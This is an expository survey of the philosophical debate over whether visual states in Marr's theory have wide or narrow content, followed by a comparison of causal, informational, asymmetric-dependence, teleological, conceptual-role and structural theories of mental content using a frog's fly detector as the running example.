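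Francescotti replies, without relying on broad contents, that Marr needs only the weaker assumption that the typical human being sees things correctly most of the time, since Marr was describing how the human visual system standardly operates. A man in an environment that didn't suit his eyes might still be wrong about nearly everything he saw, and Marr's approach could explain his errors as departures from normal functioning. So the duplicate may have the same contents as his counterpart here but be mistaken.

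Morton argued in 1988 that a theory of vision must allow for error. A state can be mistaken when its normal cause is absent only if it keeps its content on that occasion. Morton infers that a state's content stays the same when its correlation with outside conditions changes. That inference goes too far, because a state can keep its content on a few odd occasions, or even through one unlucky person's whole life, while the content still depends on what normally causes that state in the rest of the population. On Burge's account, V is such a state.

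Morton makes a stronger case for a more modest claim, that the rules for matching the two eyes' images operate in the same way whether their results are true or false, and would keep operating even in a snowstorm. Facts about the environment explain why the rules usually succeed, but we don't need those facts to describe how the rules operate. Morton thinks this is compatible with Burge's view that the content of the rules depends partly on the environment.

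### When the whole species is wrong

Francescotti's reply deals with one misplaced human, but Burge meant his argument to cover whole species too. We can therefore imagine that the world of cracks contains a whole species whose members are physically just like us and whose ancestors always lived there.

The typical member of this species enters V when it is in front of a crack. If V represents a shadow, the typical member is wrong every time. So if Francescotti's weaker assumption that the typical visual system is mostly right also applies to this species, V cannot represent a shadow in its members. Unless V has the same broad content in both worlds, it must represent something different in them from what it represents in us. Distinguishing the typical perceiver from the individual therefore protects individualism from the case of a stray human, but not from the case of a second population.

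Francescotti could answer that his assumption was only about human beings. We happen to see correctly most of the time, and Marr could rely on that much as a doctor relies on the normal human heart rate. The assumption implies nothing about the species in the world of cracks, which may be wrong about the cracks all the time.

This answer is consistent, but the imagined psychologists would have trouble applying it. If they studied our species and then the other, Marr's method would lead them to conclude that V represents shadows in us and cracks in the others. Their belief about the brain, however, would require V to represent the same thing in both. A geologist can reject the evidence of texture because she knows independently what makes a rock igneous. The psychologists have no independent account of what gives V its content, so they cannot tell which result is wrong. A scientist of the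 other species could claim just as reasonably that V represents cracks in both species, and that we are the ones who are always mistaken.

An individualist might doubt instead that such a species could exist. Physical duplicates make the same movements, so if we walk straight over thin shadows, they walk straight over thin cracks. This may do no harm if the cracks are small, but if what looks like solid ground to us were regularly a hole in their environment, they would soon die out. Duplicate species could therefore flourish only where their different surroundings required much the same behaviour. This considerably narrows the range of possible cases, but Burge's argument needs only one.

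The reply that the environment is only evidence thus shows that we cannot infer what individuates visual states from how Marr attributed content to them. It does not show that content is narrow, and Francescotti, who calls his own interpretation neutral, does not claim that it does. To show that content is narrow, an individualist would need to explain how facts inside the head give V one content and not another.

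Burge needs the premise that success is part of what gives a state its content, not just evidence of what that content is. He also needs a reason to say that the content is "shadow" rather than "shadow or crack". Egan needs a way to separate a theory from the explanations that make it intelligible, and she admitted in 1991 that this would take a much more sophisticated philosophy of psychology than anyone then had.

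### Burge's later replies

Burge later argued for his premise directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies five arguments for anti-individualism in his work and reports that the last, from *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), has replaced the 1986 thought experiment as the main support for his view of perception. Burge regards this argument as a priori, meaning that it does not depend on observation. He holds that only science can establish that perceptual states exist, but that if they do, relations to an environment must help make them what they are.

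*Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011) quotes a principle from the same part of the book. Roughly, nobody can have a state that represents a subject matter unless that state is associated with some correct representations that are suitably related to that subject matter.

This requires less success than the argument that Francescotti answered, since some correct representations are enough. Burge has good reason to require less, because he thinks that frequent error can be useful. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an animal may be fitter if its system for detecting predators goes off too often. An animal that flees from twenty harmless noises for every real predator is wrong twenty times out of twenty-one, but it may live longer than one that flees less readily.

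The weaker principle still counts against saying that, in the world of cracks, V represents a shadow, because that world has no such shadows for V to represent correctly. The creatures might, however, have come to represent shadows in some other way. The principle alone does not rule out the broad content "shadow or crack".

An a priori argument also avoids the objection that Burge drew too much from Marr's method, because it doesn't start from that method. But it loses the support of a successful science, and a critic can simply doubt its principle.

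Burge has also been more explicit about which environment matters. He calls it the "home environment", and *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem* (Altschul 2015) explains that it may be where a perceiver's ancestors lived, not where the perceiver lives now. So Burge and Francescotti can agree that a lone human outside the home environment keeps the usual contents and gets most things wrong. They can disagree only over cases where the whole population has a different history.

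Altschul gives an example of how that history matters. The visual system tends to treat a blurred boundary between light and dark as a change in the light, not in the surface, which is usually correct in the environment where the system evolved. A patch of pavement lit by a spotlight with a very sharp edge can look like a different colour or material. Altschul thinks anti-individualism links the regularities of the home environment to the rules that vision follows. But an individualist can accept much of this history. Past regularities may have caused our brains to develop these rules, and may be evidence of what a present state represents, without being part of what makes that state represent a shadow.

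Burge has since said more about how the environment limits content. In *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke*, Burge (2014) draws the framework from things that whole animals do, such as eating. In an interview that year, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he explains that animals dealt with certain physical things before they could represent anything, and that perception tends to represent things of those sorts. This counts against the idea that V represents a pattern of stimulation on the retina.

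It does not choose between shadows and cracks. Burge adds a requirement to settle this, that perceivers must be able to discriminate what they represent. This seems to favour the broad content, since V occurs in front of both shadows and cracks. Burge could answer that a perceiver need only tell a thing apart from alternatives common in the home environment, but he would then be assuming that the environment helps to determine content, which the individualist denies.

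In 2005 Burge called the suggestion that theories of vision don't assign contents "misinformed." In the interview with Muñoz-Suárez he rejects the separation between states and contents that Egan relies on, saying that "Contents really just are kinds of states or events." He agrees that explanations in terms of nerve cells are individualistic, but says that by themselves they show nothing about how the cells' activity relates to the wider environment, which he thinks is the subject of perceptual psychology. Egan thinks the primary goal of a computational theory is to describe the mechanism, and that explaining how an animal succeeds in its surroundings requires further assumptions about those surroundings.

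## Rival accounts of what individuates visual states

Marr's method is compatible with several views of what makes a visual state the state it is. Philosophers defending one of these views therefore had to rely on other arguments, mostly about what a theory of vision has to explain and whether content plays any part in the explanation.

### One content for both worlds

Gabriel Segal agrees with Burge that Marr's theory assigns contents to visual states and classifies the states by them. As Egan notes, Segal disputes Burge's second step, which ties a state's content to its normal cause. Segal holds that Burge's state V has the same general content in both worlds. If so, the two women are in the same psychological state, and its content is narrow.

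This view is attractive because nothing that happens later in either woman's visual system depends on whether a shadow or a crack caused V. If we say that V represents a shadow, we attribute to it a distinction that makes no difference inside her head.

Egan replies with a humorous story based on Segal's example. In her version, a mechanism called Visua tracks edges on Earth, while its physical duplicate on Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, tracks shadows. A textbook writer agrees to produce one edition of a popular book on Visua for both planets. Since "edge" would be wrong on one planet and "shadow" on the other, the new edition says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a term that covers both. Sales on Earth drop sharply because readers wanted to know how they see edges, and they now need an appendix to tell them that the edgedows on their planet are edges.

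Egan points out that "edgedow" isn't even a narrow content, because a narrow content has to be common to all physical duplicates. On a third planet, a duplicate of Visua might track something else, perhaps stains, and the description would have to become "edge, shadow or stain". It would grow with every further planet we imagined. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, observes that even in a single strange environment, the states of a human visual system might vary with some large disjunction of properties, and that we could not then say what they represented. Such a long list also wouldn't help explain how people find out what is around them until someone had cut it back down to "edge", which already helps explain that here.

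Segal's defender could replace the list with a description of what its members have in common, so that V represents "something that produces this pattern of brightness". That description is short enough, but it makes V correct almost every time it occurs. Burge's woman would then make no visual mistake when she took a crack for a shadow, and the capacity for error was supposed to distinguish a representation from a tree ring.

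V might instead represent the pattern in the image itself. In 1992 Egan saw no reason to say this, since Marr's early processes group their elements by position, length, width and orientation without interpreting them as anything. But by 2014 she allowed that when a state's external causes are too varied, a theorist may say that it represents a discontinuity in the image, partly to help readers keep track of what the mechanism is doing. This does little to help Segal, because Egan regards the choice as a matter of convenience.

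### Visex and audex

Martin Davies defended Burge's side with an example. In the example, the visex is a component of the human visual system that works out depth from the disparity between the two eyes' images. A remote creature has a physically identical component, the audex, in its auditory system, where it works out some property of sounds. Davies holds that a theory of the visex generalises over visexes as components of visual systems, and a theory of the audex over audexes as components of auditory systems. Since the visex's states represent depth and the audex's represent sound, he counts the two as different computational types.

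Egan reaches the opposite verdict by imagining that the two components are swapped. Neither creature would behave differently, and nothing inside either would change. She concludes that the visex and the audex are computationally the same. Her conclusion is stronger than individualism requires, because it makes even the rest of the brain irrelevant to the type of a component's states.

The switch shows that the two parts are interchangeable, but Davies can accept that. Two identical bolts, one holding a car's wheel and the other its number plate, are also interchangeable, yet a safety inspector has good reason to count wheel bolts separately. Davies can say that a visex becomes an audex when a surgeon moves it. What the example shows then depends on whether a theory of vision classifies parts by their use, as the inspector does, or by their build, as the bolt manufacturer does.

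Even if Davies is right, the example supports Burge less than it seems to. The human being and the remote creature have duplicate components but are not themselves duplicates. Shagrir notes in *Content, Computation and Externalism* that the difference in content might come from other states inside the same head. So an individualist about whole people could agree with Davies about the visex and the audex and still hold that physically identical people must be in the same psychological states.

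### One mechanism, two theories

Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, gives each side part of what it wants. On his account a computational theory of a mechanism has two components. There is a map, P, from each physical state to the one that follows it, and there is an interpretation, I, that pairs physical states with values of something, such as depth. The mechanism computes a function F if, for every physical state c that I interprets as an input,

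I(P(c)) = F(I(c)).

We get the same answer whether we run the machine and interpret the result, or interpret the starting state and do the calculation ourselves. If the function is doubling and the starting state stands for 3, the next state must stand for 6.

Physical duplicates share P. But they may live in places where different properties of the world depend on what reaches the eye, so a theorist could have good reason to pair the same states with depth in one place and a different magnitude in the other. Burge is therefore right that theories of two identical systems can differ only in the content they assign. Morton adds that concrete cases are hard to imagine, and finds Burge's own examples unconvincing, though not impossible.

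Within a single theory, however, Morton allows no difference in content without a difference in neural state. Without this restriction, it would be too easy to explain why vision succeeds. A theorist could say that V represents a shadow whenever a shadow causes it and a crack whenever a crack does, and the woman would never be wrong. Morton takes the restriction from Fodor, who called it methodological solipsism. Mental processes respond only to the formal properties of representations, not to what the representations are about. Morton thinks Fodor mistook this limit on what mental processes can respond to for a limit on what psychologists may mention.

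Morton's rule works only if theorists can't multiply theories at will. If dusk counted as a different environment from noon, a theorist could write a theory for each and give V different contents at the two times. Morton has a partial answer, because a new theory requires new constraints of Marr's kind, and facts such as the rigidity of objects don't change between noon and dusk. But he doesn't say how general a regularity must be to count as such a constraint.

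Lawrence Shapiro thought the whole debate was misguided. Egan traces to him an argument that starts from the visual system's overall task, which is to specify the shape and location of objects in the animal's environment. According to this argument, since the task concerns the environment, the classification of the states that perform it must too. Egan answers that a theory can use narrowly individuated states to explain something wide. A locksmith may have to explain how a key opens the door of a particular house, but she classifies the key by how it is cut.

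Keith Butler also replied to Shapiro, in *Individualism and Marr's Computational Theory of Vision* (1996). He calls Shapiro mistaken "in a fairly deep way" and argues, using a different argument from Segal's, that Marr's theory gives no reason to think that a visual state's type depends on anything outside the perceiver. In later work, which Shagrir cites with approval, Butler argued that scientists' habit of classifying visual content by its distant causes can't show that those causes are essential to it. This is close to Francescotti's position and, like it, gives no reason to think that content is narrow.

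### Egan's mathematical individuation

Egan's own account leaves content out of the classification altogether. She describes a computing system with two functions. The realization function, f_R, maps physical states to symbols. In an electronic calculator, it might map voltages above a certain level to 1 and voltages below it to 0. The interpretation function, f_I, maps the symbols to things in some domain, such as numbers or depths.

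On Egan's view, f_R alone determines the type of a computational state. The same realization functions apply to any two physically identical systems, so any computational reason to ascribe a symbol to one is also a reason to ascribe it to the other. Molecular duplicates are therefore computational duplicates, whatever environments they live in and whatever f_I assigns to them.

Egan compares f_I to a model in physics. Maxwell represented Faraday's lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes, which made some unfamiliar mathematics easier to grasp, but the liquid was not part of the theory. Contents like "edge" also show that a theory has answered the question it was meant to answer. A theory of mental arithmetic may describe a long series of changes in someone's brain, but we can see that the person is adding only when we interpret some of the states as numbers. With enough ingenuity, someone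 might also interpret the same visual states as the batting averages of the New York Mets. Egan doesn't see this as a problem, because a vision theorist needs only one interpretation that shows how the mechanism could be used for seeing.

She finds support in Marr's remarks on the retina. He gave the formula for his filter and called it "a precise specification of what the retina does" from a computational point of view, although he knew the retina does a good deal more. The formula has terms only for an array of intensities and their rates of change.

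Morton objects that Marr's top level must also include the conditions under which the function's results are true of the scene, so the interpretation is essential to that level.

In her 2014 paper, Egan partly accommodates his view. The theory proper, as she calls it there, includes the mathematical function, the algorithm and the structures it works on, as well as the facts about the normal environment that Marr used as constraints. It excludes the assignment of contents like "edge", which Egan calls an "intentional gloss".

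Egan also grants that the states have one kind of content essentially, mathematical content. The inputs to a mechanism represent the arguments of a function, and the outputs represent its values. Egan illustrates this with Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of how we reach for things. On this theory, the brain locates the hand and the target in visual coordinates and subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (10, 5) and a cup is at (30, 20), the hand has to move by the difference, (20, 15). A mariner who knows the way from his home port to his ship, and from the port to buried treasure, can find his course by the same subtraction. The mathematical content is the same for the hand and the ship. The cups and treasure are what Egan calls cognitive content, which depends on what the subtraction is used for.

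When someone in poor light mistakes a shadow for an edge, the filter in their visual system still performs its usual calculation. We say the filter has misrepresented the shadow because, this time, that calculation wasn't enough for them to see what was there.

Egan admits that neither causal nor evolutionary accounts of representation seem able to explain how a brain state represents a number, but she replies that computational science can succeed without such an explanation. Even if she is right, the theory rests on one kind of content that nobody has explained. She adds that even mathematical content has a practical rationale, because it lets scientists use functions they already understand. Her later book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, keeps the same division. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes her position as combining realism about vehicles with anti-realism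 about their content.

### The face cells

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standard and tries to meet it. Under that standard, content belongs in the theory proper only if scientists individuate states partly by their content and a natural relation, rather than the scientist's convenience, determines that content. Heemskerk thinks a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao satisfies both conditions.

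Chang and Tsao studied how cells in the temporal lobe encode faces. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and reduced the variation among them to 50 numbers. Twenty-five of these describe shape, such as the width of the face, and the other 25 describe appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They then recorded how strongly single cells responded to faces with randomly chosen values for these numbers. Each cell had its own list of 50 numbers, called its axis, and its response depended on the dot product of the face and the axis. We calculate a dot product by multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results.

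Suppose a face scores 3 for shape and 1 for appearance. A cell with the axis (2, 0) responds only to shape, giving 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, while a cell with the axis (0, 2) responds only to appearance, giving 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2. Both cells take a dot product, yet Chang and Tsao treat them as different kinds of cell. Shape cells predominate in one area and appearance cells in another, but both kinds occur in both areas, so Chang and Tsao don't distinguish them by location. Heemskerk concludes that they distinguish them by content.

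Egan could answer that the two cells compute different functions, because one doubles the first number and the other doubles the second. Heemskerk allows that we might describe the functions this finely, but replies that the numbers in a cell's axis are determined only by its observed responses to faces, not by any mathematical principle. This reply seems to confuse the two questions that Egan wants to keep apart. Chang and Tsao had to show the monkeys faces to discover the axis, but that concerns their evidence, and the cell might have that axis because of its connections to other cells.

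Heemskerk has a stronger argument when he says that we can't learn anything about face recognition from a list of 50 numbers until we know which of them describe shape. Egan would count this among the facts about what a cell's activity varies with, which her theory proper already includes. Heemskerk thinks these facts can't explain face recognition on their own, because a cell's activity varies with too many things. Faces usually appear with hands, for example, so activity that varies with faces tends to vary with hands too, even though hands play no part in recognising a face.

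He therefore proposes that content is limited to what the rest of the brain can decode. An experimenter with a computer may extract more information from a cell's firing than any other part of the brain can, but the extra information doesn't affect what the animal does. A toad eats flies, for example, but it may be able to decode only the presence of small dark dots. This limit depends on the animal rather than the scientist's convenience, so it goes some way towards meeting Egan's second condition.

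However, it would be awkward support for Burge. If no later stage of the woman's visual system can recover from V whether a shadow or a crack is present, then V's decodable content looks more like the broad content Segal proposes.

To show that content is essential, Heemskerk imagines that all faces become as flat as a mannequin's and that each gives off its own sound, which the cells come to encode in place of shape. The monkeys would either stop recognising faces or recognise them by a different strategy, so a change in content would bring a change in the system. But the cells in this example receive different signals, while Egan's argument concerned duplicates whose insides are the same, so the example doesn't address it. Chang and Tsao also showed only that they themselves could reconstruct a face from about 200 cells. As Heemskerk acknowledges, it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's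 brain reads the cells in the same way.

### Two gates and two cuts

Shagrir agrees with Egan that a system's computation is a formal structure. He objects that one physical system can have several such structures at once, and that we can't tell from its physical properties which one is the computation it performs.

His example is a device with two electronic gates. Both gates receive the same two inputs, and each emits one output. All inputs and outputs are between 0 and 10 volts. The first gate emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. The second gate emits more than 5 volts if exactly one input is above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise.

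To turn voltages into digits, we have to choose a cut, so that anything below it is a 0 and anything above it is a 1. With 1, 4 and 8 volts as typical low, middle and high values, the device behaves like this:

| Inputs (volts) | Outputs (volts) | Digits, cut at 5 | Digits, cut at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 0, 1 → 1, 1 |
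| 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| 1 and 8 | 4 and 8 | 0, 1 → 0, 1 | 0, 1 → 1, 1 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 and 8 | 0, 1 → 0, 1 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 and 4 | 1, 1 → 1, 0 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |

With the cut at 5 volts, the first gate gives a 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. The second gives a 1 when exactly one input is 1, so it is an XOR ("exclusive or") gate. If we read the two outputs as a binary number, the device adds single binary digits. For example, it turns 1 and 1 into 10, which is two in binary. With the cut at 2.5 volts and the same wiring, each gate gives a 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so both are OR gates and the device no longer adds.

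Shagrir argues that brains, being far more complicated, probably have many such structures too. Yet a theory of vision describes only the structure that the brain uses for the visual task in question. Mary and Paul may both work out depth from disparity in the same way, even though small differences between their neurons give Mary's brain an extra structure that Paul's lacks. If such extra structures counted, they would belong to different computational types, and a general theory of human vision might be impossible.

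So something has to select one structure from the many. The system's physical properties can't, since they support all the structures equally. Shagrir considers the sensory organs and the muscles, but finds that their continuous signals can also be divided in more than one way. The remaining candidates are the things the states correlate with, either in the environment or in conscious experience, and he takes these to be what we associate with content. He concludes that content helps to determine which computation a system performs.

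Only a very abstract aspect of content affects which computation a system performs. Suppose a neuron's signal runs from 0 to 10 millivolts, and it stays below 5 for green things and goes above 5 for red ones. This favours dividing the signal at 5. If the signal distinguished round things from rectangular ones at the same point, the division and the computation would be the same. Shagrir therefore agrees with Egan, against Davies, that the original visex and audex perform the same computation, because their states have the same formal structure even though they represent different things. He adds a case that neither of them considered, in which the light that reaches the visex falls into two classes at 5 millivolts, while the sound that reaches the audex falls into two classes at 2.5. One component might then use AND gates for seeing while its physical twin used OR gates for hearing. This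 would show that computation depends on the environment only if content is wide, which Shagrir leaves open.

In private correspondence with Shagrir, Egan replied by asking why facts about how objects fall into classes should count as content at all. She could also reply that the device really has a single structure with three values, low, middle and high, and that the AND, XOR and OR gates are simplified descriptions of it. Shagrir responds that we can rebuild the example so that the voltages carry one structure and the temperature of the gates carries another, with no deeper structure of this kind.

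Her best answer may be her 1992 argument, which compares whole classes of realization functions. Duplicates have all the same structures, regardless of which ones interest a theorist. This doesn't prevent a general theory of vision, because Mary and Paul can share the structure the theory describes even if Mary has others.

Shagrir anticipates something like this and offers an analogy. A physicist may treat a piece of wood and a piece of metal as equivalent because they have the same temperature, and it would be silly to object that they differ in other ways. But Egan can use the analogy too. The physicist chooses to report temperature, but that choice doesn't give the wood its temperature, and an exact duplicate of the wood would have the same temperature.

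Shagrir would reply that scientists don't decide what a brain's task is. The visex extracts depth and doesn't digest food, whatever anyone asks about it. Egan can agree and say that this is a fact about the job the visex does, just as it is a fact about the job of one of the two bolts that it holds a wheel in place.

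## Theories that separate evidence from what fixes content

The argument over Marr's theory kept returning to the lack of an agreed theory of content. Philosophers have proposed several theories since the late 1970s. On each theory, some fact fixes a state's content, and an observation is evidence of that content only to the extent that it bears on that fact. People who accept different theories will therefore look for different evidence, and they may agree on every observation but disagree about what it shows.

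### One afternoon's recordings

Philosophers often compare these theories by applying them to a frog, which darts out its tongue at anything suitably small and dark that moves past its eyes. Suppose a researcher records from a cell in the frog's visual system that sets off this response. In one afternoon the cell fires a hundred times: 50 times at flies, 20 times at small edible beetles and 30 times at lead pellets that the researcher rolls past. It stays silent when a fly sits still or when something large looms up. How many of the hundred firings were mistakes depends on what the firing represents:

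| What the firing represents | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | 50 | 50 |
| Food | 70 | 30 |
| A small, dark, moving thing | 100 | 0 |

On the crudest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Pellets caused 30 of the firings, so pellets are part of the content and the frog made no mistakes. No frog could ever make one, because anything new that set off the cell would also become part of the content. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because the theory yields a content with an "or" in it, such as "fly or beetle or pellet", where we expected something simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that explaining error and explaining content are the same task here, since "fly" can be the content only if pellets are excluded.

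Correlation is still good evidence. If a fly is in view 5 per cent of the time and half the firings are at flies, a firing raises the probability of a fly from 5 to 50 per cent. But it raises the probability of food to 70 per cent and of a small, dark, moving thing to 100 per cent. A broader candidate is always at least as probable as any narrower one it includes. If we always chose the candidate that best fitted the firings, we would keep choosing broader ones until we reached a content that made error impossible. Recording more firings would make the percentages more exact, but it wouldn't settle how broad the content is.

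The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. Someone who hears "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may think of a dog when no dog is present. The question caused the thought, but the thought's content isn't "dog or question". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other causes that a theory has to exclude, including foxes in poor light, LSD and electrodes.

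One remedy, which Dennis Stampe introduced in 1977, is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. Pellets don't count, because people don't normally roll them past frogs. If flies are the only small dark things that move about the frog's pond, that leaves "fly" as the candidate, and a survey of the pond is better evidence of content than the researcher's experiment. But flies set off the cell by casting an image on the retina, and that image is as normal a cause as the fly. Fodor also objected that even if the firing means "fly" in the pond, we need a reason to say that it still means "fly" in the laboratory, and not "fly or pellet".

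### What a firing guarantees

Dretske started from indication, a stricter relation than correlation. By his definition, an event R indicates a condition C only if, while certain background conditions hold, the probability of C given R is one. The connection need not be a law of nature. If only people ring the doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them, a ringing bell no longer indicates that someone is there.

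A state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, so indication alone can't account for error. Dretske therefore added the idea of function that he had applied to gauges. A state represents the condition it has the function of indicating. It acquires that function when evolution or learning recruits it to produce some movement because it indicates that condition. After that, the state can misrepresent by occurring when the condition is absent.

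On this theory, the content of the frog's state depends on the pond where its ancestors' detectors came to control their tongues. The afternoon's pellets came later, so they don't affect it. If every small, dark, moving thing in that pond was a fly, the firing indicated a fly with probability one. But it also indicated food and a small, dark, moving thing, so all three contents are still possible. If one in a hundred was a drifting seed, the probability of a fly was at most 0.99, so the firing indicated neither a fly nor food, and only "small, dark, moving thing" is left. Dretske could say that the background conditions excluded seeds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to specify such conditions without arbitrariness or circularity.

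Dretske was more concerned about another ambiguity, which he illustrated with ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside these bacteria pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into the low-oxygen mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. In that case, the magnets are wrong if they represent where oxygen is scarce, but right if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field. The magnets helped earlier bacteria by indicating both.

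In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that condition. Its state would then have no fixed list of nearer signals to represent instead. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so the list is complete by then. The proposal would also imply that inborn detectors, probably including the frog's, have no definite content. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for a state to have any content.

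### Which cause depends on which

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to normal conditions or functions. On his theory, a state S represents Xs if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If other things cause S, they do so only because Xs do, and Xs don't cause S only because the other things do.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so if Xs lost their power to cause S, the other things would lose theirs at once.

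Foxes in bad light make us think of dogs only because dogs make us think of dogs. If dogs stopped making us think of dogs, foxes would stop too, but foxes could stop without dogs stopping. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. He also required the dependence to hold in the present, which rules out cases like Pavlov's, where a bell makes a dog salivate because food did so earlier, and the salivation doesn't represent food.

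In the frog's case, "fly" fails the theory's second condition. The frog can't tell a fly from a pellet, so a change in its eyes or brain that stopped flies from firing the cell would also stop pellets, and vice versa. "Small, dark, moving thing" does better. If flies became large and white, they would no longer fire the cell, but small, dark, moving things still would. If small, dark, moving things stopped firing the cell, flies as they are now would too.

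But by the same reasoning, the cell seems to represent the image on the retina, which is even closer to the cell. If small dark things began to cast a different image, they would stop firing the cell, while the old image would still fire it. If many different images can fire the cell, the result may be worse, because there may be no single cause on which all the others depend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through both versions of this objection for a thought about dogs.

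A researcher who accepted Fodor's theory would need experiments that break one causal link and test whether the others survive, because a list of everything that fires the cell wouldn't show which causes depend on which. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected to the theory itself. They argued that current from an electrode could trigger almost any brain state whether or not anything in the outside world ever did, so the current's ability to trigger a state doesn't depend on whether dogs or flies can trigger it.

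Critics also ask why the dependence exists. Foxes presumably make us think of dogs only because we mistake them for dogs. But that explanation assumes the thought is about dogs, which the theory was supposed to explain.

### What the detector is for

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that content depends on biological function, and that functions come from past selection. On this view, an organ's function is whatever explains why selection favoured organs of that type. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of salivary glands, whose function is to secrete saliva because selection favoured them for secreting it.

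Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. If all the small, dark, moving things near a frog's pond were flies, snapping at small, dark, moving things was as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that a trait is selected for a property only if that property helped cause the selection. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping kept animals alive. Likewise, flies kept frogs alive because they were nutritious, and a beetle would have done as well. This counts against "fly", the content people most often give in informal descriptions of the frog.

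It doesn't decide between the other two candidates, because both properties helped cause the selection. Frogs got food by detecting small, dark, moving things. Neander gives a similar example of a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can graze on higher ground, where it eats better in summer. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects together.

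Millikan chooses between the candidates by looking at the system that uses the firing and asking which condition had to hold on the occasions when using it helped that system to be selected. The frog got fed only when there was food where it snapped, so the firing represents frog food, and firing at the 30 pellets was a mistake. The firing need not have been reliable, since a detector that was right one time in ten could still represent food if those meals were enough to keep frogs alive. On this theory, the best evidence of what the firing represents comes from the diet and ecology of the frog's ancestors.

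Neander looks instead at the system that produces the firing. A visual system can be selected for responding to something only if it did respond to it, and no frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value. Frogs' eyes responded to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the firing represents, and responding to the pellets was not a mistake. Errors are still possible, since frogs with damage to the brain's thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. On this theory, the afternoon's recordings are excellent evidence of what the firing represents, as long as the frog's eyes respond to the same things its ancestors' eyes did.

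Neander also has an answer to the problem of the retinal image. The visual system was selected for responding to the image because that was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. So the firing represents the object rather than its image.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu separates the two theories more sharply. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation puts some of them into a brain state, B, whenever they see red. They enjoy being in B, so each morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climbers escape predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley below. On Millikan's theory, B represents that there are no snorf in that direction. On Neander's, it represents red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them, and that a modern kimu may never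 have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts that B represents the absence of snorf even so. The flag doesn't settle the dispute, because both theories are compatible with what the kimu do. The theories differ over whether B misrepresents the situation when the kimu see the flag, as Millikan's implies, or correctly represents red, as Neander's does.

Neander's theory fits better with the usual scientific account of vision, in which a visual system must represent an object's visible features before it can represent invisible ones, such as being nutritious. Millikan's theory better explains why the frog has the detector, but it risks making contents too specific. An infected fly, or a fly with a crow standing nearby, would not have helped the frog, so the theory may imply that the firing represents "healthy food with no crow about". Nicholas Agar avoids choosing between them and proposes "small, dark,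 moving food", which includes every property that helped cause the detector's selection.

### Role, structure and task

Conceptual-role theorists hold that a state's content depends on how it interacts with other states, especially on the inferences it supports. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes principles based on information, which concern what causes a state, from principles based on use, which concern what the state causes. Conceptual-role theories rely on principles based on use.

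A person who thinks that something is a fly can infer that it is an insect and that it may land on the butter. When the frog's detector fires, the frog turns and snaps, and as far as anyone knows, not much else follows. The detector's role is probably too simple to distinguish "fly" from "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", so a conceptual-role theorist might say that the frog's state has no definite content. David Papineau reached a similar conclusion by another route about creatures without separate beliefs and desires. A researcher looking for a richer role would study what happens after the detector fires. If hungry frogs snapped at more things than well-fed ones, or if frogs that had swallowed a pellet began to ignore pellets, the case for "food" would be stronger.

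Chalmers thinks use works better than information for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, but says use often leaves content indeterminate. So many theorists now combine the two.

A different approach starts from maps. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, sets out a widely accepted account by Paweł Gładziejewski on which an internal structure represents something partly by resembling its structure. The resemblance requires a one-to-one mapping from parts of the vehicle to parts of the target, and a relation on each side that matches the other. If a and b are parts of the vehicle, a′ and b′ the corresponding parts of the target, and R and R* the two relations, then

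if a R b, then a′ R* b′.

On a road map, if one dot is above another, the town it marks is north of the other town. For an internal state to represent its target through this kind of resemblance, the resemblance must also guide what the system does, even when the target is absent, and the system must be able to detect its errors.

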